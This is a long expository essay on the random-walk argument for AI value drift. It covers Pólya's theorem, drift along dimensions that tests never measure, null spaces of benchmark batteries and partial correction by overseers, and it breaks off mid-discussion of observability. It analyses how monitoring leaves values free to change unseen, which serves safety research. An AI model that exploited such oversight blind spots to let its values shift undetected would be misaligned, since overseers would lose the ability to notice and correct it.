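# The random-walk argument for value drift along unmonitored dimensions

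## The argument and its parts

Value drift is an unintended change in an AI system's values, measured from where they started. *Value Drift*, the LessWrong forum's entry on the subject, covers both people, whose beliefs shift with experience, and AI systems, which may come to interpret their goals differently as they learn. The random-walk argument concerns drift across a long series of AI systems in which each one helps to build and align the next. Its conclusion is that the last system's values will be far from the first's, even if every step goes nearly right and the errors share no common direction. The argument treats the values of successive systems as a random walk, which is a path made of random steps, each independent of the last. It requires only copying errors, not a system that deceives its overseers or competition that rewards bad values.

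### Value space, handoffs and monitoring

Value space is a space in which each point is a complete set of values and each axis is one respect in which values can differ. For example, scoring an assistant on honesty, care for strangers, deference to correction, respect for privacy, and caution about irreversible actions gives a point in a five-dimensional version of this space. A successor that is slightly less honest and slightly more cautious sits at a nearby point.

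Psychologists built spaces of this kind for people long before anyone applied them to machines. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten dimensions, including power, tradition and self-direction, and *ValueBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models, assumes that values project onto several measurable dimensions. Ten is a convenient number of dimensions, but it hardly covers everything that can change. Roger Dearnaley's essay *What's Your P(WEIRD)?* (February 2026) estimates roughly a billion, based on the amount of information in the human genome and in the books that record human culture. Most of the difference between these numbers comes from how finely one chooses to describe values. The dimensions also aren't necessarily independent. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that many language models represent moral, economic and grammatical goodness in overlapping ways, although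 people clearly distinguish moral from grammatical goodness.

A handoff is one step in which an AI system, or a process relying on it, shapes the values of the next system. For example, a system that writes training examples for its successor, or grades the successor's answers, influences what the successor values. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats models as an evolving population that passes on training data, features of architecture, and the objectives used in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Successive updates to a single system also count as handoffs. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "intent drift" for successive updates that shift an agent's priorities away from its intended goals. The same survey describes an inaccurate summary that becomes the basis of a reusable skill,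 whose apparent success then reinforces the original mistake. The random-walk argument assumes a milder kind of error, one that is as likely to go one way as the other.

Overseers cannot check everything. A monitored dimension is a direction in value space that some test measures and that overseers correct when it moves. An unmonitored dimension is a direction along which a system can move without changing any test result. Suppose the developer of the five-trait assistant tests honesty and deference to correction, and retrains the system whenever either score slips. Care for strangers can then wander from one handoff to the next while the test reports stay clean. (A test whose results nobody acts on falls between the two definitions. For the purposes of drift it is as good as no test, because nobody pushes the values back.)

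Unmonitored directions need not correspond to named traits. If a test gives one score that rises with both honesty and caution, a successor can become slightly less honest and slightly more cautious and still get the same score. That trade-off is an unmonitored direction. Even monitors built to detect drift track only a few quantities. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework of safeguards for systems that improve themselves, computes a "Goal Drift Index" from semantic, lexical, structural and distributional signals. A change in how a system would treat people who never come up in the monitored tasks could leave all four unchanged.

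### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI system's values are a point in a space of many dimensions.
2. Each handoff adds a small error. The errors are independent of one another and have no preferred direction.
3. Overseers measure some dimensions and correct movement along them.
4. Along the remaining dimensions nobody corrects the errors, and nothing else reverses them.
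5. A random walk in three or more dimensions may never return to its start.
6. So, after enough handoffs, the values lie far from where they began, and the tests do not reveal it.

The premise about random walks is a theorem that George Pólya proved in 1921. *On some random walk problems* (2018) states it for a walker on a regular grid. The other premises are claims about AI systems and their overseers, and any of them could be false.

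A good deal hangs on the word "adds". Each successor in the series copies its immediate predecessor, errors included. Write v₀ for the original position along the unmonitored dimensions and e₁, e₂ and so on for the errors at successive handoffs. The position after n handoffs is then

vₙ = v₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If developers instead made every generation from the same fixed original, each generation's position would be v₀ plus a single error, no matter how many came before it. Such a fixed reference is an anchor, and the argument assumes there is none.

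Across many imagined series of handoffs that all start at v₀, errors with no preferred direction cancel on average, and the mean position stays at v₀. But only one series actually happens, and a single walk is typically some distance from that mean.

### Failing to return and having nothing to pull back

In this list, the claim that the walk does not return to its start is easy to confuse with the claim that nothing pulls it back, but the two need different evidence.

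Whether the walk returns is a mathematical question once the properties of the steps are known. The argument depends on errors at different handoffs being independent, unbiased, and spread over at least three unmonitored directions. An experimenter could check much of this by closely observing a modest number of handoffs.

A restoring force pulls values back toward their starting point in proportion to how far they have moved. Whether one exists is an empirical question that depends on what else is acting on the system. Possible sources include the human-written text that each generation learns from, a written specification that stays the same, corrections on monitored dimensions that also shift unmonitored ones, and a system's own efforts to keep its goals. A weak force would be nearly undetectable at any single handoff because the random error is much larger, but it could still determine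 where values end up after a thousand handoffs. Detecting it requires either long chains of models or a comparison of systems at different distances from the starting point, to see whether those farther away tend to move back toward it.

Of the two, the missing pull matters more to the argument, because people fear distance from the original values. A system whose values returned to their exact starting point once in ten thousand handoffs would be no safer between those returns.

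### Where the parts come from

The argument as a whole has no single author. Its parts come from writers who mostly had other subjects in mind.

The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea of a random walk to the history of human values. Hanson observes that values have drifted consistently over time, that the trend looks like a random walk, and that there is no obvious limit to how far it can go. How much this should trouble someone depends on how quickly their regard for other values falls as those values become more distant from their own. One reader replied by asking about the dimensions of the space, saying that swings between left and right eventually reverse, but a random walk in a high-dimensional space does not return to its starting point. The reader's remark, a couple of sentences long, essentially applies Pólya's theorem to values in general without naming it.

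Hanson doubts that value drift is especially an AI problem, because human culture can already express a very wide range of values. AI systems will also, at least for a while, take on roles that people once filled, which should keep their values fairly human. Hanson thinks it may be possible to build AI systems that keep their values in a small, protected and redundantly stored module. Those values would drift less from within than human values do, although competition and shifts in influence would still change which values prevail. Hanson worries about the pace of change, whatever causes it. Hanson's doubt has some force against the broad claim that AI makes drift worse, but Hanson also allows that the risk from AI values lies mainly in the period after people stop overseeing AI closely and often. That period has already begun for unmonitored dimensions, since people do not oversee them.

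In a later post, *Culture-Oriented History*, Hanson uses dimension differently. He argues that highly adaptive cultures, meaning those likely to win out over rivals, occupy only a tiny fraction of a high-dimensional space. A culture that starts in a good spot and moves mostly at random will therefore tend to become less adaptive, even if selection pushes it weakly in the right direction. This argument does not depend on whether the walk ever returns to its starting point.

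Garrett Baker's *Value drift threat models* considers drift across a succession of AIs. Baker imagines a highly capable AI with "a thousand shards of desire", one of which happens to be care for humans. It builds a successor with a different thousand, the successor does the same, and eventually only the shards preserved at every step remain. Seeking power and building tools survive because the environment rewards them whatever else a system wants. Care for humans probably does not, since each successor understands it differently and nothing outside a sufficiently powerful system pushes it back. Baker leaves open that the system might notice the change and stop it, or might notice and take it for moral progress. The process is closer to a filter than to a random walk, since only some traits have support, but it gives a reason to think that care for humans is one of the dimensions with no restoring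 force.

Dearnaley's essay comes closest to making the whole argument. Dearnaley describes a random walk in a space of about a billion dimensions, so large that the path never meaningfully repeats, and explicitly asks whether any anchor or restoring force would hold values in place. But the values that drift are those of humans, who live among superintelligent AIs that want whatever people want and give people the means to change their own wants. The AIs are aligned at every step, and there are no handoffs between them. Dearnaley presents the random walk as a hunch, one of several ways such a feedback loop might behave, and expects the walk to end eventually at some strong attractor that locks values in. Several readers objected that a superintelligence would foresee this and prevent it.

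Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the gap in monitoring an economic treatment in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which models alignment as a quantity τ between 0 and 1. Human safety work and the values inherited from human-made data raise τ. A drift term, η × Δm, lowers it, where Δm is the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can verify, and η is how fast agents diverge when nobody can check them. If firms use AI to check AI, the two share blind spots, and the model multiplies η by a large penalty. Catalini, Hui and Wu write that errors accumulate "orthogonally to human values" as agents train on one another's output. That phrase fits the random-walk picture, but the equation does not, because its drift term always lowers alignment and a single number cannot represent movement in other directions. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose a related Alignment Drift Hypothesis, in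 which random drift gradually defeats a fixed set of checks.

### Whether values form a space at all

One can object to the argument's first premise. Perhaps values are not points in a space, and the "distance" between two sets of values is only a figure of speech.

A language model does not give answers stable enough to fix its values as a single point. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two leading models five times each on a subjective task, choosing an emoji for a message, at a low randomness setting. Over half of the queries drew inconsistent answers. They conclude that a model's values are a distribution of responses. Distances can also mislead, even where the points are well defined. A reward function is a rule that scores what a system does, and the obvious way to compare two of them is by the ordinary geometric distance between their scores. *Partial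 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that two functions can be far apart by this measure and still rank every possible way of behaving identically, or be close together and rank them in opposite order.

The trouble with clouds is the easier to answer, since clouds have centres and the distance between centres can be measured. Zhang and colleagues themselves placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in one space with Schwartz's ten dimensions. Their distance measure reflects how much one would have to move and reshape one cloud to turn it into another. The largest distance between any two national groups of people was 0.484. Most of the models were farther than that from even the nearest country, and about 92% of the squared distance came from a shift of the centre. This shows that a value can be spread out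 and still have a location, but it isn't evidence of drift over handoffs, because the study compares models with people at one moment, on survey questions.

Better distances exist for reward functions. *STARC* (2023) introduced a family of them that track worst-case regret, which is how much worse a system could do by the original goals if it pursued the other goals instead. EPIC, a widely known earlier measure, does not bound that regret from above or below. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version that runs from 0 to 1. Near 0, two reward functions rank ways of behaving in about the same order, and near 1 in about the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart, meaning they have little to do with each other. If drift erased every trace of the original values, one would expect it to end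 at roughly 0.5, with the system indifferent to the old goals rather than hostile to them. Such a scale limits how far values can drift, but the outcome can be bad without reaching that limit.

Value drift can also be judged by how bad its results are, without measuring the distance between values. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a system's value function catastrophic if optimising for it ever harder drives the world toward the worst outcome by human standards, whatever the starting conditions and the method of optimisation. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible states. People score three of the states 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and score the fourth, in which two trains collide, 0. The system agrees on the first three but scores the collision 1.0, so it will cause a crash. They prove that when people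 regard no state as perfect, any error rate that allows disagreement on even one state also allows some catastrophic value function. The result shows what can happen under powerful optimisation, but doesn't give the probability that a random error would be catastrophic.

So the objection does not remove the worry about accumulated change, which needs only some measure of how bad a change is by the original standards. But badness alone has no axes, so there is no count of dimensions to which Pólya's theorem could apply. Someone who gives up the geometry can still argue that uncorrected errors accumulate and do harm, but not that the number of dimensions keeps values from returning to where they started. The railway example also undermines the assumption that small errors do small harm. If one wrong score out of four is enough for a collision, the damage could come at the first handoff rather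 than after many steps of a random walk.

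## What the random-walk theorem proves about return and distance

Pólya's theorem concerns a walker on an endless grid who moves at each step to a neighbouring grid point, with an equal chance for each neighbour. A point on a line has two neighbours, a point in the plane has four, and a point in d dimensions has 2d. Pólya wanted to know whether such a walker is certain to come back to the starting point. According to Scientific American's *This mathematician proved a brilliant theorem to justify his social awkwardness*, he took up the question after repeatedly running into the same student and fiancée on a stroll in the woods outside Zurich and worrying that he seemed to be snooping. The problem of two walkers meeting reduces to the problem of one walker returning, because the gap between two independent random walks is itself a random walk. (For the same reason, two developers who start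 from one model and make independent errors will end up with systems that drift apart from each other as well as away from the original.)

A walk is recurrent if it is certain to return to its start, and transient if it may never return. Pólya proved that the walk on a grid is recurrent in one and two dimensions and transient in three or more.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

The proof works by counting visits. Suppose the walker returns with probability q. Each return puts the walker back in the original situation, with the same chance q of returning again. Counting the start itself as a visit, the expected number of visits is

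1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q)

If q is the probability that a random walk ever returns to its starting point, the expected number of visits to that point, counting the start, is finite when q is less than 1 and infinite when q equals 1. Popov's *Two-Dimensional Random Walk* determines which case holds by adding up the probability that the walk is at its starting point at each time, including time zero, because this sum equals the expected number of visits.

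The walker can return to its start only after an even number of steps. Because many steps cancel, its distance from the start after 2n steps is typically of order √n. In d dimensions, a region of that radius holds on the order of n^(d/2) grid points, and the walker is roughly equally likely to be at any of the points near the middle that it can reach in an even number of steps. The chance of being exactly at the start is therefore of order n^(−d/2). In one dimension, the sum of these chances over all n has terms like 1/√n and grows without limit. In two dimensions, the terms are like 1/n and the sum also grows without limit, but only logarithmically. In three dimensions, the terms are like 1/n^1.5 and the sum is finite.

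A direct count gives the same rate. To be back at the start after 2m steps, the walker must have taken exactly m steps in positive directions and m in negative ones, which has probability about 1/√(πm). The m positive steps must also divide among the d axes in the same way as the m negative steps. *Extending Pólya's random walker beyond probability I. Complex weights* (2025) bounds the chance of such a match by the probability of the most likely division, which is of order m^(−(d−1)/2). Multiplying the two gives m^(−d/2). Steps along each extra axis must also balance, which lowers the chance of return by another factor of about √m. After 100 steps the chance of being at the start is about 8% on a line, 0.6% in the plane and 0.07% in three dimensions.

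The expected number of visits in three dimensions is about 1.516, so the probability of ever returning is 1 − 1/1.516, or about 0.34. MathWorld's *Pólya's Random Walk Constants* gives 0.19 for four dimensions, 0.14 for five and 0.07 for eight. *On Pólya's random walk constants* (Gaunt, Nadarajah and Pogány, 2023) gives a closed formula for every dimension from three up, and *On Pólya's 4D random walk constant* (Gaunt, 2026) gives a simpler one for four.

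For the argument about values, the behaviour in very high dimensions matters more than these exact constants. *Analytical results for the distribution of first return times of random walks* (2021) gives an expansion whose first term puts the probability of return in d dimensions at roughly 1/(2d), which is also the chance that the second step reverses the first. In three dimensions, about half of all walks that ever return do so on the second step, and in eight dimensions about six in seven do. In the billion-dimensional space that Dearnaley suggested, the probability of return would be about one in two billion, and nearly all of it would come from the second error undoing the first. Once a high-dimensional walk has taken more than a few steps, it has essentially no chance of returning to its exact starting point.

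### From grid steps to copying errors

Unlike steps on a grid, errors in copying values could change several values at once, by amounts that follow no fixed scale. One handoff might make a successor slightly less honest, slightly more cautious and much less interested in privacy. With errors like these, even a one-dimensional walk has no chance of returning exactly to its starting point, so "return" has to mean coming back to within some chosen distance of it.

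Kai-lai Chung and Wolfgang Fuchs extended Pólya's result to walks of this kind in 1951. *Non-homogeneous Random Walks*, by Menshikov, Popov and Wade, gives a version for errors that are independent, follow the same distribution at every step, average to zero and have a finite variance. The errors must also spread over all d dimensions rather than lie in a flat slice of the space. Under these conditions, the walk is recurrent for d = 1 and d = 2 and transient for d of 3 or more. Transience here means that, for any given distance from the original values, the walk eventually moves beyond it and never comes back within it.

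The argument needs this extension because it applies directly to the sum v₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … that defines the positions. Its conditions are fairly weak. In three or more dimensions, the conclusion holds even without finite variance, so an occasional enormous error would not restore the original values.

The requirement that errors follow the same distribution at every handoff is more restrictive, because it rules out developers who get better at copying. If the typical error at the k-th handoff were 1/k times the first, the variances would have a finite sum, and the typical distance from the original would never exceed about 1.3 times the size of the first error, no matter how many handoffs followed or how many dimensions the space had. Improvement has to be fairly quick to keep the distance bounded. If errors shrank only as 1/√k, the typical distance would still grow without limit, though extremely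 slowly.

The assumption of independence is easier to relax. Suppose each error tends to repeat part of the one before, so that the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5 and halves with each further handoff. Over a long series, this triples the mean squared distance, but the distance still grows with the square root of the number of handoffs.

### Why the threshold at three matters little

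The developer in the earlier example scores an assistant on five traits but tests only honesty and deference to correction. Three traits remain unmonitored: care for strangers, respect for privacy, and caution about irreversible actions. Adding a test for privacy would leave two. This would change the situation very little, even though, by the theorem, the values along those two dimensions would be certain to come back near where they started, whereas with three unmonitored dimensions they might never return.

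One reason is that certain return can take extremely long. On a line, the chance that a grid walk has not yet returned after 2n steps is about 1/√(πn). That comes to 8% after 100 steps and 0.8% after 10,000. The probability falls so slowly that the expected waiting time is infinite. In the plane the wait is longer still. Popov gives the probability that a planar walk gets farther than a distance R from its start without having returned as approximately

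1/(1.03 + (2/π) ln R)

A two-dimensional random walk has about a 40% chance of getting ten step lengths from its start before first returning. In Popov's examples, a walker who sets out from the centre of Paris with one-metre steps has about a 15% chance of reaching the edge of the city, some 5,000 metres away, before first coming back. A walker who starts at the centre of the Milky Way would return there only about thirty times on average before leaving the galaxy. The walk is recurrent, but that doesn't keep the walker close to the start.

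The other reason is that distance grows in the same way on both sides of the threshold. Suppose the values have moved by a displacement S and the next error is e. The new squared distance is

|S + e|² = |S|² + 2 S·e + |e|²

The middle term averages to zero because the error has no preferred direction, and the last term is never negative. So the mean squared distance rises at every handoff by σ², the mean squared size of an error, wherever the values are. For the grid walk, Menshikov and colleagues find that the increase is exactly 1 per step in every dimension. After n handoffs the root-mean-square distance is σ√n, so a hundred times as many handoffs makes the distance ten times as large, in any number of dimensions.

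In the example, suppose each handoff adds an independent error of about 0.1 to each unmonitored trait. After 100 handoffs, the typical distance from the original is 1.73 with three unmonitored traits and 1.41 with two. The privacy test stops one trait from drifting, which reduces the typical distance by only about a fifth. A test that reduced the number of unmonitored traits from four to three would have cut the distance by a slightly smaller proportion, without crossing any threshold.

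Distance also grows with the number of dimensions, d, if the error on each axis has a fixed typical size s. In that case σ² = ds², and the distance after n handoffs is s√(nd). If the total size of the error, σ, is fixed instead, adding dimensions spreads the same error over more axes, and the distance stays at σ√n.

Both cases can occur. Describing honesty as ten sorts of honesty instead of one does not make a handoff any sloppier, so the total should stay the same. Taking account of a further trait, which the handoff also copies imperfectly, adds to it. This matters for claims that rest on very large numbers of dimensions. With a billion axes and an error of only 0.001 on each, a single handoff would move the values by more than 30 units, while the same billion axes with a fixed total error would move them no farther than three would. A large count of dimensions therefore cannot show that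 drift is large. Someone who makes the argument has to estimate the total error per handoff separately. (A constant bias of size μ would add a displacement of nμ, which grows in proportion to n and so eventually exceeds the random part.)

### What extra dimensions do change

Suppose any values within a distance r of the original are acceptable. Since the mean squared distance rises by σ² at each handoff, the walk first leaves the acceptable region after about (r/σ)² handoffs on average. If r is ten times the typical error, that is about 100 handoffs. If the total error per handoff is fixed, the number of dimensions doesn't affect this average, but it does affect the chance that the walk returns to the acceptable region.

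Brownian motion is the smooth random movement that a walk approaches as its steps become very small and very frequent, and for Brownian motion there is an exact formula. In three or more dimensions, a Brownian path that starts at distance R from the centre of a ball of radius r ever reaches the ball with probability

(r/R)^(d−2)

For the quantity 1/|x|^(d−2), where |x| is the distance from the centre, the average over any sphere that does not enclose the centre equals the value at that sphere's midpoint. Random movement therefore leaves its expected value unchanged. The path starts where the value is 1/R^(d−2). It then either reaches the ball, where the value is 1/r^(d−2), or escapes to infinity, where it is zero. The expected final value must equal the initial value, which gives the formula above for the probability of reaching the ball. In one and two dimensions the path is certain to reach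 the ball.

If values have drifted to twice the acceptable distance, the chance that they ever return to the acceptable region is 1/2 in three dimensions and 1/256 in ten. A walk that starts at the original values spends, on average, a total of about d/(d−2) times (r/σ)² handoffs inside the region, where d is the number of dimensions, r is the region's radius and σ is the typical error per handoff. If the radius is ten typical errors, the total is 300 handoffs in three dimensions, 125 in ten, and just over 100 in a thousand. A walk in few dimensions leaves the region and returns many times, but in many dimensions nearly all of its time inside comes before it first leaves.

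In high dimensions, a walk is also much less likely to end near its start by chance. The typical distance after n handoffs is σ√n, but on a line a single walk can easily end much closer than that because its errors happened to cancel. With many independent axes, small displacements on some are offset by large ones on others, so the total distance hardly varies from one walk to the next. The table compares three measures, and its last column assumes that the errors have the same bell-shaped distribution on every axis.

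| Dimensions | Chance that a grid walk ever returns to its start | Chance of re-entering a ball from twice its radius | Chance of being less than half the typical distance away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1/2 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1/4 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 1/64 | 2% |

The last column falls steadily, with no abrupt change between two and three dimensions. It is the most relevant column for judging whether the system in use today is still near the original, because it concerns a given moment rather than an unlimited future.

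A model from evolutionary biology addresses the same question for a single step. In 1930 Ronald Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space of traits, with one point as the best possible combination. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes how Fisher set aside how likely mutations of different sizes are, and asked only how likely a mutation of a given size is to be an improvement. For drifting values, the best point is the original set of values, and the corresponding probability is that the next error moves the values closer to it.

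Suppose a point is a distance z from its target and takes a random step of length z/5. The step brings the point closer only if the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the target exceeds 0.1. In three dimensions, 45% of random directions satisfy this. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d in size, so as d grows, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the target. The typical cosine is 0.1 at d = 100, where 16% of steps bring the point closer, and 0.05 at d = 400, where 2% do. *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* illustrates the geometry in two dimensions, drawing the points of equal fitness as circles around the best one. A step tangent to a circle ends outside it, farther from the best point, because the circle curves away from the step.

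Biologists use the term "cost of complexity" for the slower adaptation of organisms with more traits, as *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* explains. The paper finds that greater complexity leads to larger steps when the optimum keeps moving, but the original values in the drift argument stay fixed, so the fixed optimum is the right comparison. Evolution also has selection, which preserves the rare helpful mutation and discards many harmful ones, whereas nobody discards changes along an unmonitored dimension.

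Fisher's percentages depend on the size of the step relative to the distance travelled. In 100 dimensions, a walk with steps of fixed length is five step lengths from its start after about 25 handoffs, and its next error has a 16% chance of reducing that distance. After 10,000 handoffs it is about 100 step lengths away, and the chance is 48%. The low percentages therefore apply to the early part of a walk, when there have been fewer handoffs than dimensions. Later, nearly half of all errors reduce the distance, but it keeps growing because the errors that increase it do so by slightly more on average.

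### Spaces with edges

All this assumes that values can drift without limit, which may be false. A system cannot be more than completely dishonest, and the normalised distance between reward functions cannot exceed 1. If the space is bounded, the distance grows with √n only until the walk has spread across it, and then stops growing.

In a bounded space, the walk is certain to return in any number of dimensions, and the average wait is finite. Suppose that each trait has ten possible levels, that errors can eventually lead from any combination of levels to any other, and that an error is as likely to lead from one combination to another as it is to lead back. In the long run, the walk then spends equal time at every combination. The average number of handoffs between visits to a given combination equals the total number of combinations, which is a thousand for three traits and ten billion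 for ten.

For larger targets too, the mean wait is the reciprocal of the target's share of the space. If acceptable values take up half the range of every trait, they make up an eighth of the space with three traits, about a thousandth with ten, and less than a billionth with thirty. The mean includes waits between visits at consecutive handoffs, so a walk that has been away for some time would usually take longer to return. The argument's claim that the walk may never return is therefore strictly false in a bounded space. With thirty independent traits, though, the mean wait is more than a billion handoffs, which no series of AI systems is likely to reach.

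An edge to the space of possible values limits the damage, which helps if the worst possible values are tolerable. But it only pushes values back into the space, not toward the original values as a restoring force would.

### Errors that depend on where the values are

The theorem also assumes that errors have the same distribution at every position. There is no strong reason to expect this of AI systems. A successor might copy familiar values accurately and strange ones badly, or get the kind of value right and its strength wrong. Errors could then average to zero at every point even though their size in each direction depended on the current position.

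Georgiou, Menshikov and colleagues (2016), in *Anomalous recurrence properties of many-dimensional zero-drift random walks*, proved that zero-drift random walks can be either recurrent or transient in any number of dimensions from two up. Whether a walk is recurrent depends on how much of each step lies along the line from the start through the current position, and how much lies sideways to it. Small steps along that line take the walker inward as often as outward and by the same amount. Sideways steps always increase the distance. By Pythagoras' theorem, one of length s from distance R leaves the walker at √(R² + s²), about s²/(2R) farther out. Sideways steps are impossible in one dimension but make up nearly all steps in a thousand dimensions.

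Georgiou and colleagues assume that, far from the start, each step has a constant total variance V, of which a constant part U lies along the line to the start. The walk is transient if 2U is less than V and recurrent if 2U is greater than V. In an ordinary walk in d dimensions, steps vary equally in all directions, so U is V/d and the condition for transience becomes d > 2. Pólya's threshold therefore comes from the assumption that errors are equally large in every direction. In the plane, the walk escapes if sideways errors are even slightly larger than errors along the line to the start. In ten dimensions, the walk comes back if errors along that line are at least three times as large as errors along each sideways axis.

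A series of handoffs could have that second property, for example if successors reliably inherit the direction in which their predecessors deviate from the original but not the size of the deviation. But in a space with a thousand dimensions, the errors along that one line would have to be more than thirty times as large as those along any other, which seems unlikely.

Georgiou and colleagues also proved that the share of time any of these walks spends in a bounded region shrinks to zero, even if the walk is recurrent. In their main example, the mean squared distance still grows by V at every step, just as it does for an ordinary walk. If errors vary with position, the theorem's conclusion about return can fail, but distance still grows as long as the errors keep averaging to zero and do not die away.

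### Which dimensions count

A count of axes, such as Schwartz's ten or Dearnaley's billion, is a poor guide to the value of d, because the count rises as the description gets finer. If a developer replaces one score for caution with ten scores that always rise and fall together, the space gains nine axes, but the values can't move in any new way.

The effective dimension is the number of directions in which drift really moves. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, defines it for a set of data as the number of unrelated dimensions that would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. One common measure is the participation ratio. To compute it for drift, one collects the errors from many handoffs and finds the independent directions along which they vary, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The participation ratio is then

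(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the errors are equally large in d directions, this equals d. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in each of 999 others, it is about 4.

The participation ratio suits the random-walk argument because, for Gaussian errors, it exactly replaces d in the formula for how much the squared distance varies between walks, relative to its average. For a walk over those thousand unequal directions, this variation is about the same as for an ordinary walk in four dimensions, so the walk has a fair chance of ending much nearer to the original than average.

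Pólya's theorem and its extensions count every direction in which the walk has some variance, however small. If drift moves freely in two directions and a hundred times less in a third, the walk is transient, just as it would be if all three were equal. But it would take an enormous number of handoffs for the third direction to noticeably affect whether the walk returns, and until then it would look like a walk in the plane. This is another reason to distrust the threshold at three dimensions, because two processes that nobody could tell apart over a thousand handoffs can fall on opposite sides of it.

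The number of effective dimensions in which AI values drift is an empirical question, but there are reasons to expect it to be smaller than the number of nameable traits. Models that represent moral, economic and grammatical goodness in overlapping ways may not be able to change one without changing the others. The number is hard to measure because, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, the participation ratio is strongly biased when there are few samples. They studied patterns of activity in biological and artificial neural networks, but the same problem applies to value drift. Twenty observed errors can span at most twenty directions, so an experimenter who watched twenty handoffs could not get a participation ratio above twenty, even if the errors were spread over a thousand.

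## Correcting some dimensions and leaving others free

Developers test their systems and retrain the ones that fail, so an uncorrected random walk overstates how far values would drift in practice. In a more realistic model, overseers correct some dimensions while the rest drift freely.

### Two kinds of coordinate

Let x be the displacement of one value from its original position, and suppose that each handoff adds an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation s. On a monitored dimension, overseers measure x and remove a fraction c of it before the next error arrives:

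x′ = (1 − c)x + error

On an unmonitored dimension nobody removes anything:

x′ = x + error

Once the variance V of a monitored value has settled, it must be the same before and after a handoff. So V = (1 − c)²V + s², which gives

V = s²/(c(2 − c))

The statistics text *Autoregressive Models* gives the same formula, written in terms of 1 − c, and a variance of ns² after n steps for the uncorrected walk. If overseers remove half of the displacement at each handoff, the variance of a monitored value settles at 1.33s² within a few handoffs, because only about a thousandth of any error is left ten handoffs later. The variance of an unmonitored value grows without limit because its errors don't shrink.

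Suppose overseers monitor 90 of 100 dimensions, with s = 1 and c = 0.5. After 50 handoffs, the monitored dimensions contribute 90 × 1.33, or about 120, to the expected squared distance from the original values. The other ten contribute 10 × 50, or 500. The total is about 620, compared with 5,000 without correction, so correction reduces the typical distance from about 71 to about 25.

That is a large improvement, but four-fifths of the remaining squared distance comes from the ten free dimensions. They contribute more than the 90 monitored dimensions after about 12 handoffs. After 500 handoffs they contribute 5,000, while the monitored ones still contribute 120.

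Correcting the monitored values more thoroughly would hardly help. If overseers removed all of the inherited displacement each time (c = 1), only the latest error would remain on each monitored dimension, and the total after 50 handoffs would fall from 620 to 590. Monitoring one more dimension at the old strength would instead lower the total to about 571. Even if overseers also removed the latest error before releasing each successor, so that the 90 monitored dimensions contributed nothing, the total would still be 500.

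The model also assumes that the number of free dimensions stays the same, which may be too optimistic. Catalini and colleagues describe two kinds of work that escape human checks: work that costs more to check than the check is worth, such as auditing every line of a huge AI-written codebase, and work whose results take too long to appear. They argue that the range of work AI can do grows faster than the range people can check. Suppose each handoff adds one new unmonitored dimension to the original ten. After 50 handoffs, the new dimensions contribute about 1,225 to the expected squared distance. Their contribution grows with the square of the number of handoffs, so the distance itself eventually grows in proportion to the number of handoffs, as it would under a constant bias, even though every error is unbiased.

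### Tests that measure mixtures

Most tests measure more than one value. Whether an assistant will help someone read a partner's messages depends on its respect for privacy, its care for strangers and perhaps its deference to the user. One can write the score on each test as a weighted sum of the displacements. The weights for each test form one row of a matrix C, so the scores are y = Cx.

A displacement z changes no score if Cz = 0. These displacements form the null space of C, which describes in general form what overseers leave uncorrected. Its dimension is the number of dimensions of the value space minus the number of independent tests, counting a test only if its score can't be calculated from the scores on tests already counted.

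In the five-trait example, suppose one test measures honesty plus caution and another measures deference to correction. The null space then has three dimensions: care for strangers, respect for privacy, and the trade-off between honesty and caution described earlier. A third test that measured honesty, caution and deference together would not shrink the null space, because its score is the sum of the other two. A developer could run a thousand benchmarks and still have a large null space if most of them measure the same few combinations.

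Mixed tests also spread the drift across all the traits. If each of 90 tests measures a random mixture of 100 traits, the null space still has ten dimensions and the expected squared distance after 50 handoffs is still 620, but no trait is wholly free or wholly monitored. Each drifts at about a tenth of the free rate and has a variance of about 6 after 50 handoffs, so checking the traits one by one would not reveal a neglected one.

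This calculation assumes that overseers restore a score by making the smallest change in values that is sufficient. Suppose honesty falls by 1 and the combined score for honesty and caution falls with it. The smallest repair raises both traits by 0.5, which leaves honesty at −0.5 and caution at +0.5. Retraining could also restore the score by raising caution alone by 1, which would leave honesty at −1 and caution at +1. The system would then be farther from its original values than it was before the correction.

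### Inferring what nobody measures

Tracking measured quantities for long enough can sometimes reveal an unmeasured one. Control theory, the branch of engineering for steering systems that change over time, gives the exact conditions under which this is possible.

Lall's *Observability and state estimation* gives the example of a particle that crosses a plane at constant velocity. Four sensors take readings of its position once a second, each with a typical error of 1. No sensor measures velocity, and the particle moves only 0.05 units per second, far less than the error in a single reading. But velocity can still be estimated because it changes the particle's position, which the sensors do measure. Over 100 seconds the particle moves five units, and the estimates of position and velocity both improve as readings accumulate.

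Let A be the matrix that takes the state of a system from one time to the next. If the initial state is x, then successive measurements without noise are Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on. A system with n state variables is observable if the first n of these measurements determine x uniquely. Otherwise, some displacements of x leave all the measurements unchanged, and these make up the unobservable subspace. This subspace can be much smaller than the null space of C, because a displacement belongs to it only if it also stays hidden at every later time. Lall shows that a displacement in this subspace never leaves it, so waiting longer does not reveal it, and that no processing of the signals can recover it.

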